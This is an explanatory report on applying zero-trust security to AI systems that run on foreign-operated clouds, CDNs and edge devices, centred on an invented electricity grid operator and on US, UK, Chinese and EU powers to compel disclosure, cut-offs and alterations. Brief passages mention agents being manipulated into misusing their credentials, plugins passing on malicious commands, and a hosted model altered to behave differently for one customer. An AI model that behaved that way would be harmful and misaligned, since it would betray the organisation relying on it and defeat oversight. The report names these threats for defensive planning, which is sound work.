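# Zero-trust security for AI systems deployed on foreign-operated infrastructure

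## What zero trust means, and why a foreign operator is a special case

Zero trust is a computer security principle under which an organisation trusts no user, device, program or network location by default, and checks each request for data or computing power against a policy before allowing it. It also applies to AI systems, many of which run partly on other companies' equipment. A typical system may use rented cloud servers, a model hosted by another company, and a content delivery network (CDN, a group of servers near users that filters, caches and forwards their traffic). It may also use edge devices, which are computers placed where data is produced, such as in an electricity substation.

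The home organisation is the public body or company that deploys the AI system and is responsible for its data. An operator is a company that runs infrastructure or a model for the home organisation. A foreign operator is one that a foreign government can lawfully compel to hand over data, change its service or stop serving a customer. Security engineers developed zero trust to defend against intruders who get inside the network. A foreign operator is a different danger, and zero trust only partly protects against it.

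### From the network boundary to the single request

Organisations used to concentrate their defences at the edge of their network. A firewall kept outsiders away, and anyone logged in behind it could reach many files and programs. An attacker who got past the firewall could therefore move from machine to machine with little to stop them. Cloud services and remote work then meant that staff, devices and data no longer sat behind one firewall.

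Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, trace the reaction back to a US defence project called "black core", which moved security from the perimeter to individual transactions, and to the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers that publicised "de-perimeterisation" in 2004. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term zero trust. Their document is Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and later guidance still builds on it. It describes zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions, one request at a time and with the least privilege the task needs, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Seven tenets spell this out:

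1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, including traffic inside its own network. Location alone earns no trust.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that will do. Permission for one resource does not open another.
4. A dynamic policy determines access. It takes in the identity of the requester, the application and the state of the device, and sometimes behaviour, time of day or reports of active attacks.
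5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all devices that it owns or that connect to its resources.
6. Authentication (who is asking?) and authorisation (may they?) come before access, and both recur while the session lasts.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve its security.

Rose and colleagues present the tenets as ideals that an organisation may not fully meet. The practical aim is to shrink what they call the implicit trust zone, the area where everyone is trusted because they passed the last checkpoint. They compare it to the gate area of an airport, where passengers, crew and staff mix freely after a single screening. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource.

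### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer at a state-owned electricity grid operator asks an AI assistant about a substation's switching manual, which is stored in a protected document repository. NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, a companion to a later practice guide, describes the steps that follow.

The document store has already had to prove its identity and pass a health check, and it repeats both at intervals. The engineer's request goes first to a gateway in front of the store, which acts as the policy enforcement point, the component that carries out access decisions. The gateway forwards the engineer's identity and credentials to the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow the request. The decision point also checks what this account may read, whether the laptop has its security updates, and whether threat reports mention the software on it. It then sends back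 "allow" or "deny". If the answer is "allow", the gateway opens a session between the engineer's software and the store.

An organisation's decision rule can require a request to meet every criterion on a list, or it can add up a weighted score and compare it with a threshold. It can also judge each request alone or take the requester's history into account. Rose and colleagues prefer rules that use history, because a thief with a valid password may never ask for anything forbidden. In their example, a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly asks for more than 100. A rule that judged each request alone would approve them all, so detecting the thief requires comparing the requests with the officer's usual pattern.

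Checks continue after the session opens. The gateway monitors what the engineer's software sends, periodically requires fresh proof of identity, and cuts the connection if the decision point withdraws its approval. NIST acknowledges that judging every request centrally and in real time may take too many resources, so in most cases the enforcement point will apply rules it already has.

According to the same account, an enforcement point cannot check a message that it cannot read. If the session is encrypted end to end, someone must either place the enforcement point where the traffic is in plaintext (unencrypted form) or forward plaintext to it. This has large consequences for foreign hosting, because whoever runs the enforcement point may see the data it guards.

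### What an AI system holds

An ordinary business application has a database and some user accounts. An AI system spreads sensitive material over more places, and some of them do not look sensitive at first sight:

- Prompts, meaning what users type plus whatever instructions and text the software adds. An engineer's questions during a storm can show which lines are in trouble.
- Retrieved documents. Many systems search an internal collection and paste the best passages into the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The passages then travel to wherever the model runs.
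- Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages so that software can search by similarity. A vector database stores them. Making an embedding involves no secret key, so it is no form of encryption, and the numbers deserve the same care as the text.
- Logs of prompts, answers and access decisions.
- Fine-tuned weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and fine-tuning adjusts them with an organisation's own data. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the adjusted version is the part worth stealing.
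- Agent credentials, the keys and tokens with which an AI agent (a model that takes actions through other software) reaches mail, databases or control systems.

Most of these appear in *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), published by ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency. The agency warns that knowing a model's weights can help an attacker carry out other attacks, and that a plugin, software connecting the model to a business application, can pass on malicious commands. Zero trust itself creates a problem with logs, because its seventh tenet calls for collecting as much data as possible, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the stored data becomes a target.

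Agents fit the 2020 scheme least well. Rose and colleagues did not settle how software agents should authenticate themselves when they administer security systems, and noted that an agent may need only a simple key where a human would need two proofs of identity. An attacker could steal that key or manipulate the agent into misusing it. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), by ANSSI and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), recommends narrow access rights, transparent decisions, and human supervision of critical decisions for systems built on language models.

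According to *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), SP 800-207 does not mention model files, the origin of training data or attacks on a running model. The paper proposes identifying and verifying data, models, the pipelines that build them and inference (running a trained model to produce an answer) separately. Its threat model has four classes of adversary: external attackers, insiders, supply-chain adversaries and nation-state actors who can use long-running intrusions and unknown software flaws. None of these classes covers an operator that opens its own systems under a lawful order from its government.

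### The operator beneath the checks

The checks described so far apply only to requests, and the company that runs the machine under the checkpoint can get at data without making one. It controls the hardware and host software, so it can copy a disk or read a running program's memory, unless that memory is specially protected. It also runs the control plane, which is the accounts, consoles and management software that customers use to configure, update and switch off a cloud service. Often it runs the identity service too, in which case it can issue a valid sign-in for any user, and the decision point will allow access as designed.

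Rose and colleagues hold that zero trust should treat an organisation's own network and a service provider's network alike. This is sound advice for networks, since the organisation encrypts and authenticates everything on both, but the same reasoning does not cover the components that do the checking. In the scenario they call the most common, a headquarters with scattered offices, the decision components often run as a cloud service because that usually gives better availability. They warn that an administrator could change the rules, an attacker could take over the component that opens connections, and a hosting provider could accidentally take the decision service offline, which might "prevent an entire enterprise from functioning". They recommend logging and auditing every configuration change and running copies in several locations. These measures work well against mistakes and intruders,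 but they do much less to protect against the operator itself if the log sits on its machines and all the copies run in its data centres.

Newer guidance assumes that more of the system may be compromised, but still relies on controlling access. The *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), assumes that users, devices and infrastructure may all be compromised, and responds with rigorous authentication and authorisation of all access requests.

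Some operators let customers approve or reject access to their data. Microsoft offers this to users of its Azure cloud through Customer Lockbox, which applies when one of its engineers needs to see customer data, for instance to solve a support case. The feature gives the home organisation a real say over routine maintenance, and it also covers the OpenAI models that Azure hosts. But Microsoft does not ask for approval in emergencies outside its standard procedures, such as a major outage. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company, access can also occur without a request to the customer when data is accidentally exposed to an engineer or in response to external legal demands. The operator therefore decides which kinds of access need the customer's approval, and a government order can bypass that approval.

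### A breached operator and a compelled one

An intruder in the operator's systems and an order to the operator can both result in somebody else reading the customer's data. They call for different defences because the operator behaves differently in each case.

An intruder works against the operator as well as the customer. The operator wants to find the intruder, employs staff to look for unusual behaviour, and is usually obliged to warn the customer. Microsoft's *Azure for secure worldwide public sector cloud adoption* commits the company to notifying customers of a data breach within 72 hours of declaring an incident. Afterwards the operator fixes the vulnerability and the customer changes its keys.

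When an operator complies with a legal order, its own authorised staff do the work with their ordinary tools, so the activity need not look unusual. The law may also forbid the operator from warning its customers. Microsoft says that US providers can neither confirm nor deny receiving a demand that is subject to secrecy. Changing the keys afterwards doesn't help if the operator also holds the new ones. A compelled operator is in one respect a milder threat than an intruder, because an order has a legal basis and normally a defined target, while an intruder takes whatever is in reach.

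Such orders take three forms. A disclosure order requires the operator to hand over data or help with surveillance. An alteration order requires it to change the product, for instance by weakening a protection. A cut-off order, which may be a sanction or an export control, requires it to stop serving a customer. Zero trust helps least against cut-off orders. *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, a notice from Germany's cybersecurity coordination centre (NKCS), reports that the BSI sees zero trust's protective effect mainly in confidentiality and integrity and excludes availability.

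Large operators routinely receive demands for data. US law enforcement agencies sent Microsoft 5,587 demands for consumers' data between July and December 2025. Of these, 115 (about 2%) were warrants for content that the company stored in other countries. The count covers private customers, so it is little guide to how often anyone seeks a foreign utility's data. But the warrants show that storing data abroad does not by itself put it beyond the reach of US law enforcement.

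Brackett (2025), in the Atlantic Council paper *Cloudbusting*, argues against starting from nationality when deciding whether to use a foreign company. Brackett says cloud customers must be able to rule out risks that include excessive access by the provider itself, but thinks rules about headquarters and location overlook the technical measures that decide how secure a system is, and invite workarounds. One example is the "digital escort" arrangement that ProPublica uncovered at Microsoft. The US Defense Department restricted who could work on its systems, so Microsoft had people with security clearances but little technical expertise supervise engineers, some of whom were in China. Microsoft has reportedly ended the practice for the department.

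Brackett's argument is strong when the threat is an intruder, because being based in the home country doesn't make a company secure. It is less conclusive when the threat is a lawful order. Jurisdiction determines who can give the order, and the technical design determines what the operator can deliver when it obeys. A home organisation with foreign suppliers can do little about jurisdiction, so its remaining task is to establish, for each component, what the operator could read, alter or stop.

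### The grid operator

The engineer's employer, an invented company, has an AI system with four main parts. A chatbot answers customers' questions about bills and power cuts, and its traffic passes through a foreign CDN. An assistant for engineers uses an open-weight model, fine-tuned on maintenance reports, that runs on GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) in a foreign company's cloud. The assistant draws on grid documents stored at home. The same model writes the chatbot's replies, and questions too hard for it go to a stronger model hosted by a foreign company. In the substations, edge devices read sensors and camera images and warn the control room of failing equipment, but they do not switch anything themselves. A foreign vendor updates their software.

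The table shows the setup as the company first built it, for convenience and without special protection. It lists the document store and the sign-in service separately because the other parts depend on them.

| Part | Who operates it | Plaintext it sees | Who holds the keys | What fails if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDN in front of the chatbot | Foreign CDN company | Customers' questions, the replies, any names and account numbers in them | The CDN company, for the chatbot's web address | Customers cannot reach the chatbot |
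| GPU servers with the open-weight model | Foreign cloud company | Prompts, retrieved passages, answers, fine-tuned weights | The cloud company, through its key service | Assistant and chatbot stop answering |
| Grid documents and their embeddings | Grid operator, at home | All documents | Grid operator | The assistant answers without the company's own documents |
| Hosted model for hard questions | Foreign model company | The hard questions and the passages sent with them | The model company | Hard questions fall back on the weaker model |
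| Substation edge devices | Grid operator, with updates from a foreign vendor | Sensor readings and camera images | Grid operator for stored data; the vendor for signing updates | Without the devices, early warnings; without the vendor, security fixes |
| Staff sign-in and cloud console | Foreign cloud company | User names, devices, sign-in times, access rules | The cloud company, for signing access tokens | Staff cannot sign in or manage the servers |

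The company owns the building, disks and keys for the document store, which protects the stored copy. But with every question, the assistant sends a few passages in plaintext to the rented GPUs, and over some months a good part of the collection may pass through them.

The standard guidance does not fully cover two of the rows. Rose and colleagues state that the tenets do not directly apply to a public service that people use without logging in, because an organisation cannot impose its policies on strangers' devices. The grid operator can still apply them to every connection behind the chatbot. The edge devices sit among operational technology, the systems that monitor or control physical processes. NIST expressly excluded such environments from its practice guide, which documents 19 working examples of zero trust for conventional office IT.

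The size of the system will matter as soon as the company asks what it would take to run the model somewhere else. Chatbot and assistant together receive 200,000 requests a day, 12% of them in the busiest hour. An average answer has 500 output tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. For the busiest hour this gives

200,000 × 0.12 = 24,000 requests

24,000 × 500 ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 3,333 tokens a second.

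We assume that one GPU server produces 2,500 tokens a second, though real figures vary with the model, the hardware and the length of the prompts, which also take computing time to read. The company then needs two servers at peak, because one could carry only 75% of the load, and a third if it wants to be able to lose one without slowing down. Demand averages about 1,157 tokens a second over the whole day, less than half of one server's capacity. A single server would fall short only in hours with more than 18,000 requests, or 9% of the day's total.

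## What foreign governments can order an operator to do

Disclosure, cut-off and alteration orders rest on different laws. In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) faults a senior EU official for treating two American powers as one. The "kill switch" is the power to cut off access or updates through sanctions and export controls, and the "long arm" is the power to obtain data. Keeping a spare copy of the data at home helps if an operator has to stop service, but it does not prevent the operator from handing over the copy it holds. The best-known case of an alteration order is British.

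Secrecy rules make disclosure and alteration orders more harmful. A home organisation that doesn't know about an order cannot respond by hiring lawyers, asking its own government to intervene or moving its data, so it keeps sending new data to the same operator. Cut-off orders are hard to hide because the organisation notices when the service stops.

### Disclosure to police and prosecutors

US investigators obtain customers' data from operators mainly under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. In 2013 they served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Ireland, and in 2016 a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover emails stored abroad. Congress reversed the result in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). Its central rule, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2713*, requires a provider to disclose communications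 and records "within such provider's possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States.

*Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), a paper by the legal scholar Peter Swire and two colleagues, describes control as the factor that replaced location. To find "control" in other litigation, some American judges have required a legal right to obtain the documents, while others have accepted the practical ability to get them. Under the practical reading, the technical design of a service affects what a court can order, because an operator whose staff can copy a customer's disk controls what is on it, wherever the disk is.

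The procedure depends on the type of data. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets these rules:

- For the contents of communications, such as emails and stored files, investigators can use a search warrant, which requires probable cause. For contents more than 180 days old, or contents that a remote storage or computing company holds, the statute also accepts a subpoena or court order if the customer gets notice, which the government can sometimes delay.
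- For other records, such as connection logs, a court order is enough. Investigators must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation.
- For basic details, including a customer's name, session times, network address and means of payment, a subpoena is enough.
- With no court involved, investigators can require a provider to preserve what it already has for 90 days, and then for another 90.

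Microsoft commits in its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* to requiring a warrant or its local equivalent for any content. Under the preservation rule, a request can require an operator to keep whatever data it still has on the day the request arrives, which matters for AI services that promise to delete prompts after a few weeks.

The 1986 statute covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent. That describes a model's answers, and probably embeddings and weights that a customer produced in the cloud. But this part of the statute applies only if the provider holds the material solely to store or process it, and has no authority to access it for other purposes. On a literal reading, a contract that lets a model company train on its customers' prompts could take those prompts outside these rules, including the warrant requirement. It is unclear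 how courts would treat such a contract, but a home organisation can avoid the question by refusing the training clause.

### How an operator can resist

An operator that receives a demand for content has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow it on the ground that it conflicts with foreign law. The operator must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge then weighs the two countries' interests in a comity analysis. The factors include the importance of the data to the investigation, the customer's links to the United States, the penalties the operator would face abroad and whether there are other ways to get the evidence. While the motion is pending, the operator normally has to preserve the data but not produce it.

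A foreign government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act and gives operators similar rights to object. So far the United Kingdom and Australia have agreements, and the United States has announced negotiations with Canada and the EU. An operator with a customer in France or Germany therefore can't use the statutory challenge, but it can still invoke the older comity principles from American case law. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a white paper by the international law firm CMS, reports that no cloud provider has yet needed to test these principles, as far as the firm knows. It attributes this to American restraint, noting that federal prosecutors need approval from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs before they seek data held abroad.

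Executive agreements also let the partner country's police send orders straight to American companies. Microsoft received between 500 and 999 British orders for content this way in the first half of 2025. Britain may not use these agreements to target people in the United States, and the United States may not use them to get data on people in Britain from British providers. A customer in a third country is not excluded in this way, so using even one American operator can expose it to lawful demands from more than one government.

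### Disclosure to intelligence agencies

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) authorised US intelligence agencies to target non-Americans reasonably believed to be abroad, without a court order for each target. Officials submitted their procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which could approve them for up to a year. The agencies then sent directives to operators, which had to help. The agencies identified targets by email address or phone number and estimated that they had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

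These orders are for gathering intelligence, so they don't require suspicion of a crime. Microsoft points out that a presidential directive prohibits industrial espionage and spying to give American companies a commercial advantage. Under US law, an agency could still have a legitimate interest in how well a foreign country's power supply would withstand a crisis.

In April 2024 Congress widened the group of companies that must help with surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The definition covers telecoms, email and cloud companies, along with their parents, subsidiaries and affiliates, and now also "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to carry or store communications. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. The new definition also appears in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the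 Government*, the part of FISA that protects companies from lawsuits over their assistance.

The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that opposed the change, argues that almost every business in the United States fits this wording. It quotes Marc Zwillinger, who had advised the surveillance court in the case behind the amendment and thought the language too broad for its purpose. For AI deployments, the change mainly affects data-centre landlords. A home organisation may own its servers but rent space, power and physical maintenance from a company subject to US law. If the landlord's staff have access to the machines, the landlord can fit the definition.

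Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), existing orders and directives run until they expire, operators keep their protection from lawsuits, and the court can still hold a company in contempt for refusing to obey. The court reached a similar conclusion in 2008 about a directive to Yahoo under an earlier law that had since expired. The government had asked for a fine of $250,000 for each day Yahoo refused.

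The present approval dates from March 2026. It expires on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Supporters want to restore the law before the new Congress takes office, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects the incoming Democratic majority would otherwise reform it. Renewal was still undecided as of 18 November. The government has a strong reason to press for it, since it attributes more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing to this collection, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

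The most disputed reform would require agencies to obtain a warrant before searching the collected material for Americans' communications. Civil liberties groups want this change, but it would do little for foreign customers because it would not cover foreigners' data.

If Congress never restores section 702, agencies will generally need a separate order for each target under another part of FISA, Title I. To get one, they must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which protects most private persons abroad. This requirement protects state-owned companies much less, because FISA's definition of a foreign power includes entities that a foreign government openly acknowledges it directs and controls. Many national grid operators could fit that description.

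Agencies can also collect data without an operator's help. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, governs intelligence work outside FISA, including tapping networks abroad. It does not allow the government to compel a company to help, and Microsoft has said it would refuse a voluntary request made under it. The risk for a home organisation is that its traffic is intercepted on the way to the operator, and the ordinary zero-trust rule of securing all communication protects against this.

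### Why the location of the data does not settle the matter

Operators often advertise that they keep data in the customer's country or region. Local storage satisfies laws that require it and may shorten response times, but it offers little protection against a disclosure order if someone outside the country can access the data or instruct those who can.

The clearest case is a European subsidiary of an American company. CMS advises its clients that the subsidiary remains subject to the CLOUD Act even if it alone handles the data and does so only in Europe. A European company with no American parent can also be subject to the Act if it sells to customers in the United States. CMS also cites a paper published by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, which suggests that a European company might be exposed if it employs US nationals with access to the data.

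Canada has used the same approach against a French company. On 19 April 2024 an Ontario court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud to hand over subscriber and account data linked to four IP addresses. The data was on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud objected that the subsidiary had no access to it and that disclosure would break French law. In September 2025 the court ruled against the company, which has since applied for judicial review. If the ruling stands, a European operator with a small foreign subsidiary may have to hand over data that the subsidiary cannot access.

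A local partner offers more protection against foreign disclosure orders than a local subsidiary does. Some American companies license their software to an independent European firm, which runs the service in its own data centres with its own staff. The American company may then have neither the legal right nor the practical ability to retrieve a customer's data, so ordering it to disclose that data would produce little. But the partner still depends on the American company for updates, support and licences. Chavez distinguishes the power to obtain data, which depends on who can access it, from the power to shut off a service, which depends on the service's reliance on American inputs. Even a European-owned service can therefore stop or deteriorate if its supplier has to withdraw.

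For each component, a home organisation needs to know which companies in the group can log in, who employs the administrators, where each of these companies does business, and who can send software to the machines, as well as the storage location. A contract can name these parties, but the organisation can confirm the names only by checking the access logs and system design.

### Orders to stop the service

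American cut-off orders rest mainly on two statutes. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, and the Treasury then blocks named persons or organisations. American companies may no longer do business with them, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury also treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it. A state-owned grid operator could therefore lose its cloud service because of sanctions on its holding company.

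The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department forbid the supply of technology to a listed customer, a country or a class of users, including people of a given nationality, or for a type of use. Some of the department's rules also cover products that foreign companies make with American technology. The government can withdraw a licence for an exception "in whole or in part, without notice". In June 2026, the department used these powers to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its two strongest models. Earlier, sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had put the court's Microsoft email at risk.

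A contract offers little protection, since sanctions override any promise to keep the service running. Even a proposed measure can cause harm. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar the Swiss bank MBaer from the US financial system. The next day the bank dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, although the Treasury never completed the measure. The comparison has limits because banks depend on confidence in a way that grid operators do not, but a supplier may also start to withdraw before the law requires it.

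### Orders to change the product

The United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 explicitly allows the government to order an operator to alter its systems. Under section 253, a minister can give an operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance. The duties can include removing encryption that the operator itself applied. An independent judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the operator can ask for a review. The minister can serve the notice on an operator outside the UK and require it to act outside the UK. The operator needs the minister's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

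This power came to public attention in February 2025, when the Washington Post reported that the British government had served Apple with a notice the month before. The notice reportedly demanded access to data that users worldwide had protected with Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data only on the user's devices. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain on 21 February and challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In April the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the bare details of the case secret. The US director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October the Financial Times reported a new notice, limited to British users.

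The reported first notice was worldwide in scope, which is worrying for customers in other countries because an operator that maintains one version of its product might have weakened it for everyone. Apple instead withdrew the feature in one country, which users could see. If a company had complied quietly, they would not have known. An operator's promise that it cannot read a customer's data therefore applies only to the current version of the software, and the customer needs a way to check each new version.

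American law is less explicit about whether the government can order technical changes. In 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the passcode limits on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew the case after it found another way into the phone, so no higher court settled the question. FISA's definition of assistance includes providing access to facilities "or another form of assistance", and whether that covers technical changes is open to argument. According to CMS, the CLOUD Act neither lets the government order decryption nor requires operators to be able to decrypt.

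### Chinese law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 imposes a general duty rather than a specific procedure. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows the intelligence services to request that help, and Article 10 lets them operate at home and abroad. Anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The wording is broad enough to support ordering an operator to disclose or alter what it hosts.

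How much it adds is disputed. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, has relied on an opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that the law does not let the state make manufacturers install back doors. According to the opinion, cooperation must be lawful and Article 8 protects the rights of organisations. The American legal scholar Donald Clarke replied that such limits mean little when a company cannot realistically enforce them against the state in court. Clarke's point seems stronger for risk assessment. American operators sometimes challenge their government in court, but there is no public record of a Chinese operator doing so over an intelligence request.

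China's rule on reporting security flaws is less well known but may matter more for edge devices. Since September 2021, it has required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The state can therefore learn of a flaw before many foreign customers have a fix, without any secret order to the vendor. China can also use its Export Control Law of 2020 and its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 to stop supply.

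### The conflict with European law

European law forbids operators to obey some foreign disclosure orders. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign judgment or official decision demanding personal data can be recognised or enforced in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another for evidence. The article leaves open the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, so an operator may sometimes comply lawfully without an agreement. An operator with no valid ground risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

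Most grid documents contain little personal data, so the EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, is more relevant to them. Article 32 requires cloud providers to take technical, organisational and legal measures against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or national law. Without an international agreement, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system meets three conditions. It must require the order to be specific and to give reasons and justify its proportionality. It must allow a competent court to review the provider's objection, and it must empower that court to take European legal interests into account. Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum amount of data permissible.

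An American search warrant has a fair chance of meeting these conditions. Intelligence directives fit them poorly, mainly because they are secret. The Data Act requires a provider to tell the customer about a foreign request before complying, though notice of a law enforcement request can be delayed. US law forbids the recipient of a FISA order from ever disclosing that it exists. A provider that receives such an order for European industrial data may be unable to obey both laws.

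Neither European rule binds an American judge. But an operator that complies with an American order risks a large fine under them, and that threat can help it argue for comity. The rules also give the home organisation a legal claim if it ever learns that the operator complied. The operator still decides which law to break, under pressure from a government that can jail its executives.

Europe's position is also closer to America's than the debate suggests. The Justice Department's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) presents the CLOUD Act as a way to speed up foreign partners' access to evidence in serious cases. When it released the paper, the department said that the Act had restored earlier practice and given investigators no new authority, and that the Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires all its members to have a power of this kind.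 Britain has had its own law on overseas production orders since 2019. The EU's e-evidence rules, which have applied since August 2026, let police in one member state demand data from a provider established in another. Replacing an American operator with a British or Canadian one therefore only changes which government can give the order.

### How often it happens

Microsoft's *Enterprise Disclosures to Law Enforcement* gives the most detailed public count of police requests for business and government customers' data. In the second half of 2025, police forces worldwide made 190 such requests. Microsoft disclosed nothing in 96 cases because it rejected the request, referred the police to the customer or had no data, or because the police withdrew the request. It had to disclose content in 45 cases, 31 of them involving US authorities, and other data in the remaining 49. None of the content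 came from customers' storage in Azure, the cloud platform where an organisation would normally run its own models.

The table puts the cross-border cases beside those in Microsoft's two previous reports.

| Period | Requests worldwide for enterprise data | Non-US customers whose content, stored abroad, went to US police | Of these, in the EU or its EFTA neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 173 | 5 | 0 |
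| January–June 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 |

Microsoft described the European customer in the first half of 2025 as a US government contractor. CMS also cites Amazon's figures, which show that since 2020 the company has not disclosed to the US government any content that business or government cloud customers stored outside the United States.

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The rapporteur asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data, held by Microsoft for public bodies, would never go to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened. The figures are consistent with this, since they identify no French public body among the customers affected. The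 testimony confirmed that, as the law already implied, a company can commit to resisting orders and still have to obey them in the end.

CMS and the operators conclude that the danger is modest because orders are few, target particular accounts and can be challenged. The evidence supports this conclusion for criminal investigations. Thirteen foreign business customers in 18 months is a small number for a company of Microsoft's size, and a grid operator is unlikely to be a criminal suspect. Microsoft has also promised to challenge any government's demand for foreign public-sector data.

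The argument is much weaker for intelligence orders. Operators may report FISA orders only in wide bands and after a delay. For January to June 2025, Microsoft reported between 0 and 499 orders for content, affecting between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. These include private users' accounts as well as organisations', and one person may have several, so the figures don't show how many accounts were at foreign companies or whether any were at a utility. Targeting is also a weaker safeguard here, because no judge approves each target under section 702. The operator has the right to challenge an order, but it cannot consult the customer and may know little about why the data matters to them.

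For criminal cases, the reports include sealed orders in their totals but, as Chavez notes, never describe them. They show that US police obtained content from one customer in the EU or EFTA in late 2025, but not whether that customer was a small business or a government ministry.

Transparency reports of this kind also count demands for data, so they don't show how often governments order cut-offs or alterations. British law keeps technical capability notices secret, and no comparable figures exist for requests under China's intelligence law. Cut-offs do become visible, and publicly known cases involving cloud or AI services are rare. Rarity is less reassuring for cut-offs, because a grid operator that loses its systems even once at a critical time benefits little from the years without a cut-off.

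### What the orders would do to the grid operator

For the example, we assume that the grid operator is in an EU country, that American companies provide the CDN, the cloud and the hosted model, and that a Chinese vendor supplies the edge devices. The table shows what each order could technically achieve against the system as the company first built it, before any special protection was added. It does not cover whether a court or ministry would approve the order, and several of the alterations have no public precedent.

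| Part | Disclosure order | Cut-off order | Alteration order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDN in front of the chatbot | Customers' questions and replies, if stored or captured in transit; visitors' addresses | The chatbot's web address stops working | Copying or redirecting selected visitors' traffic |
| GPU servers with the open-weight model | Prompts, retrieved passages, answers and fine-tuned weights | Assistant and chatbot stop; data left only on the servers may be out of reach | Changed host software that copies memory |
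| Grid documents and embeddings at home | Nothing from the store itself, only passages already sent abroad | No immediate effect, unless foreign software in the store needs a licence | A manipulated update, if the store runs foreign software |
| Hosted model for hard questions | Hard questions, attached passages and any logs the company keeps | Hard questions go to the weaker model | Longer logging, or a model that behaves differently for one customer |
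| Substation edge devices | Whatever the devices report to the vendor | Warnings continue, but security fixes stop | A validly signed update with a hidden function |
| Staff sign-in and cloud console | Names, devices, sign-in times and access rules | Staff cannot sign in or manage the servers | Valid access tokens for someone else, or quietly changed rules |

The most likely order is probably a police request for chatbot data, for instance in a fraud case where a suspect wrote to the company. Such a request would be narrow and would do little harm to the grid. Intelligence agencies would more plausibly be interested in the engineers' prompts and the passages sent with them, and the company would probably never find out.

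For the edge devices, disclosure matters least because they send the vendor little secret data. The serious danger is an altered update, since the devices accept any update with the vendor's signature. The devices only give warnings, so a hostile update could not directly cause a power cut, but it could suppress those warnings or give an attacker a foothold inside the substation network.

Sign-in and the console deserve attention first. An order that affects sign-in can reach every system that staff use, including the document store at home, because it accepts tokens from the foreign sign-in service. An order that affects the hosted model leaves the other parts running.

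## Keeping identity, access decisions and logs under home control

The grid operator's first job is to bring sign-in under home control, but it also has to move the access rules and the logs. Otherwise, a foreign company that ran the policy decision point could still grant the wrong person access, and one that kept the only log could leave out the record of it.

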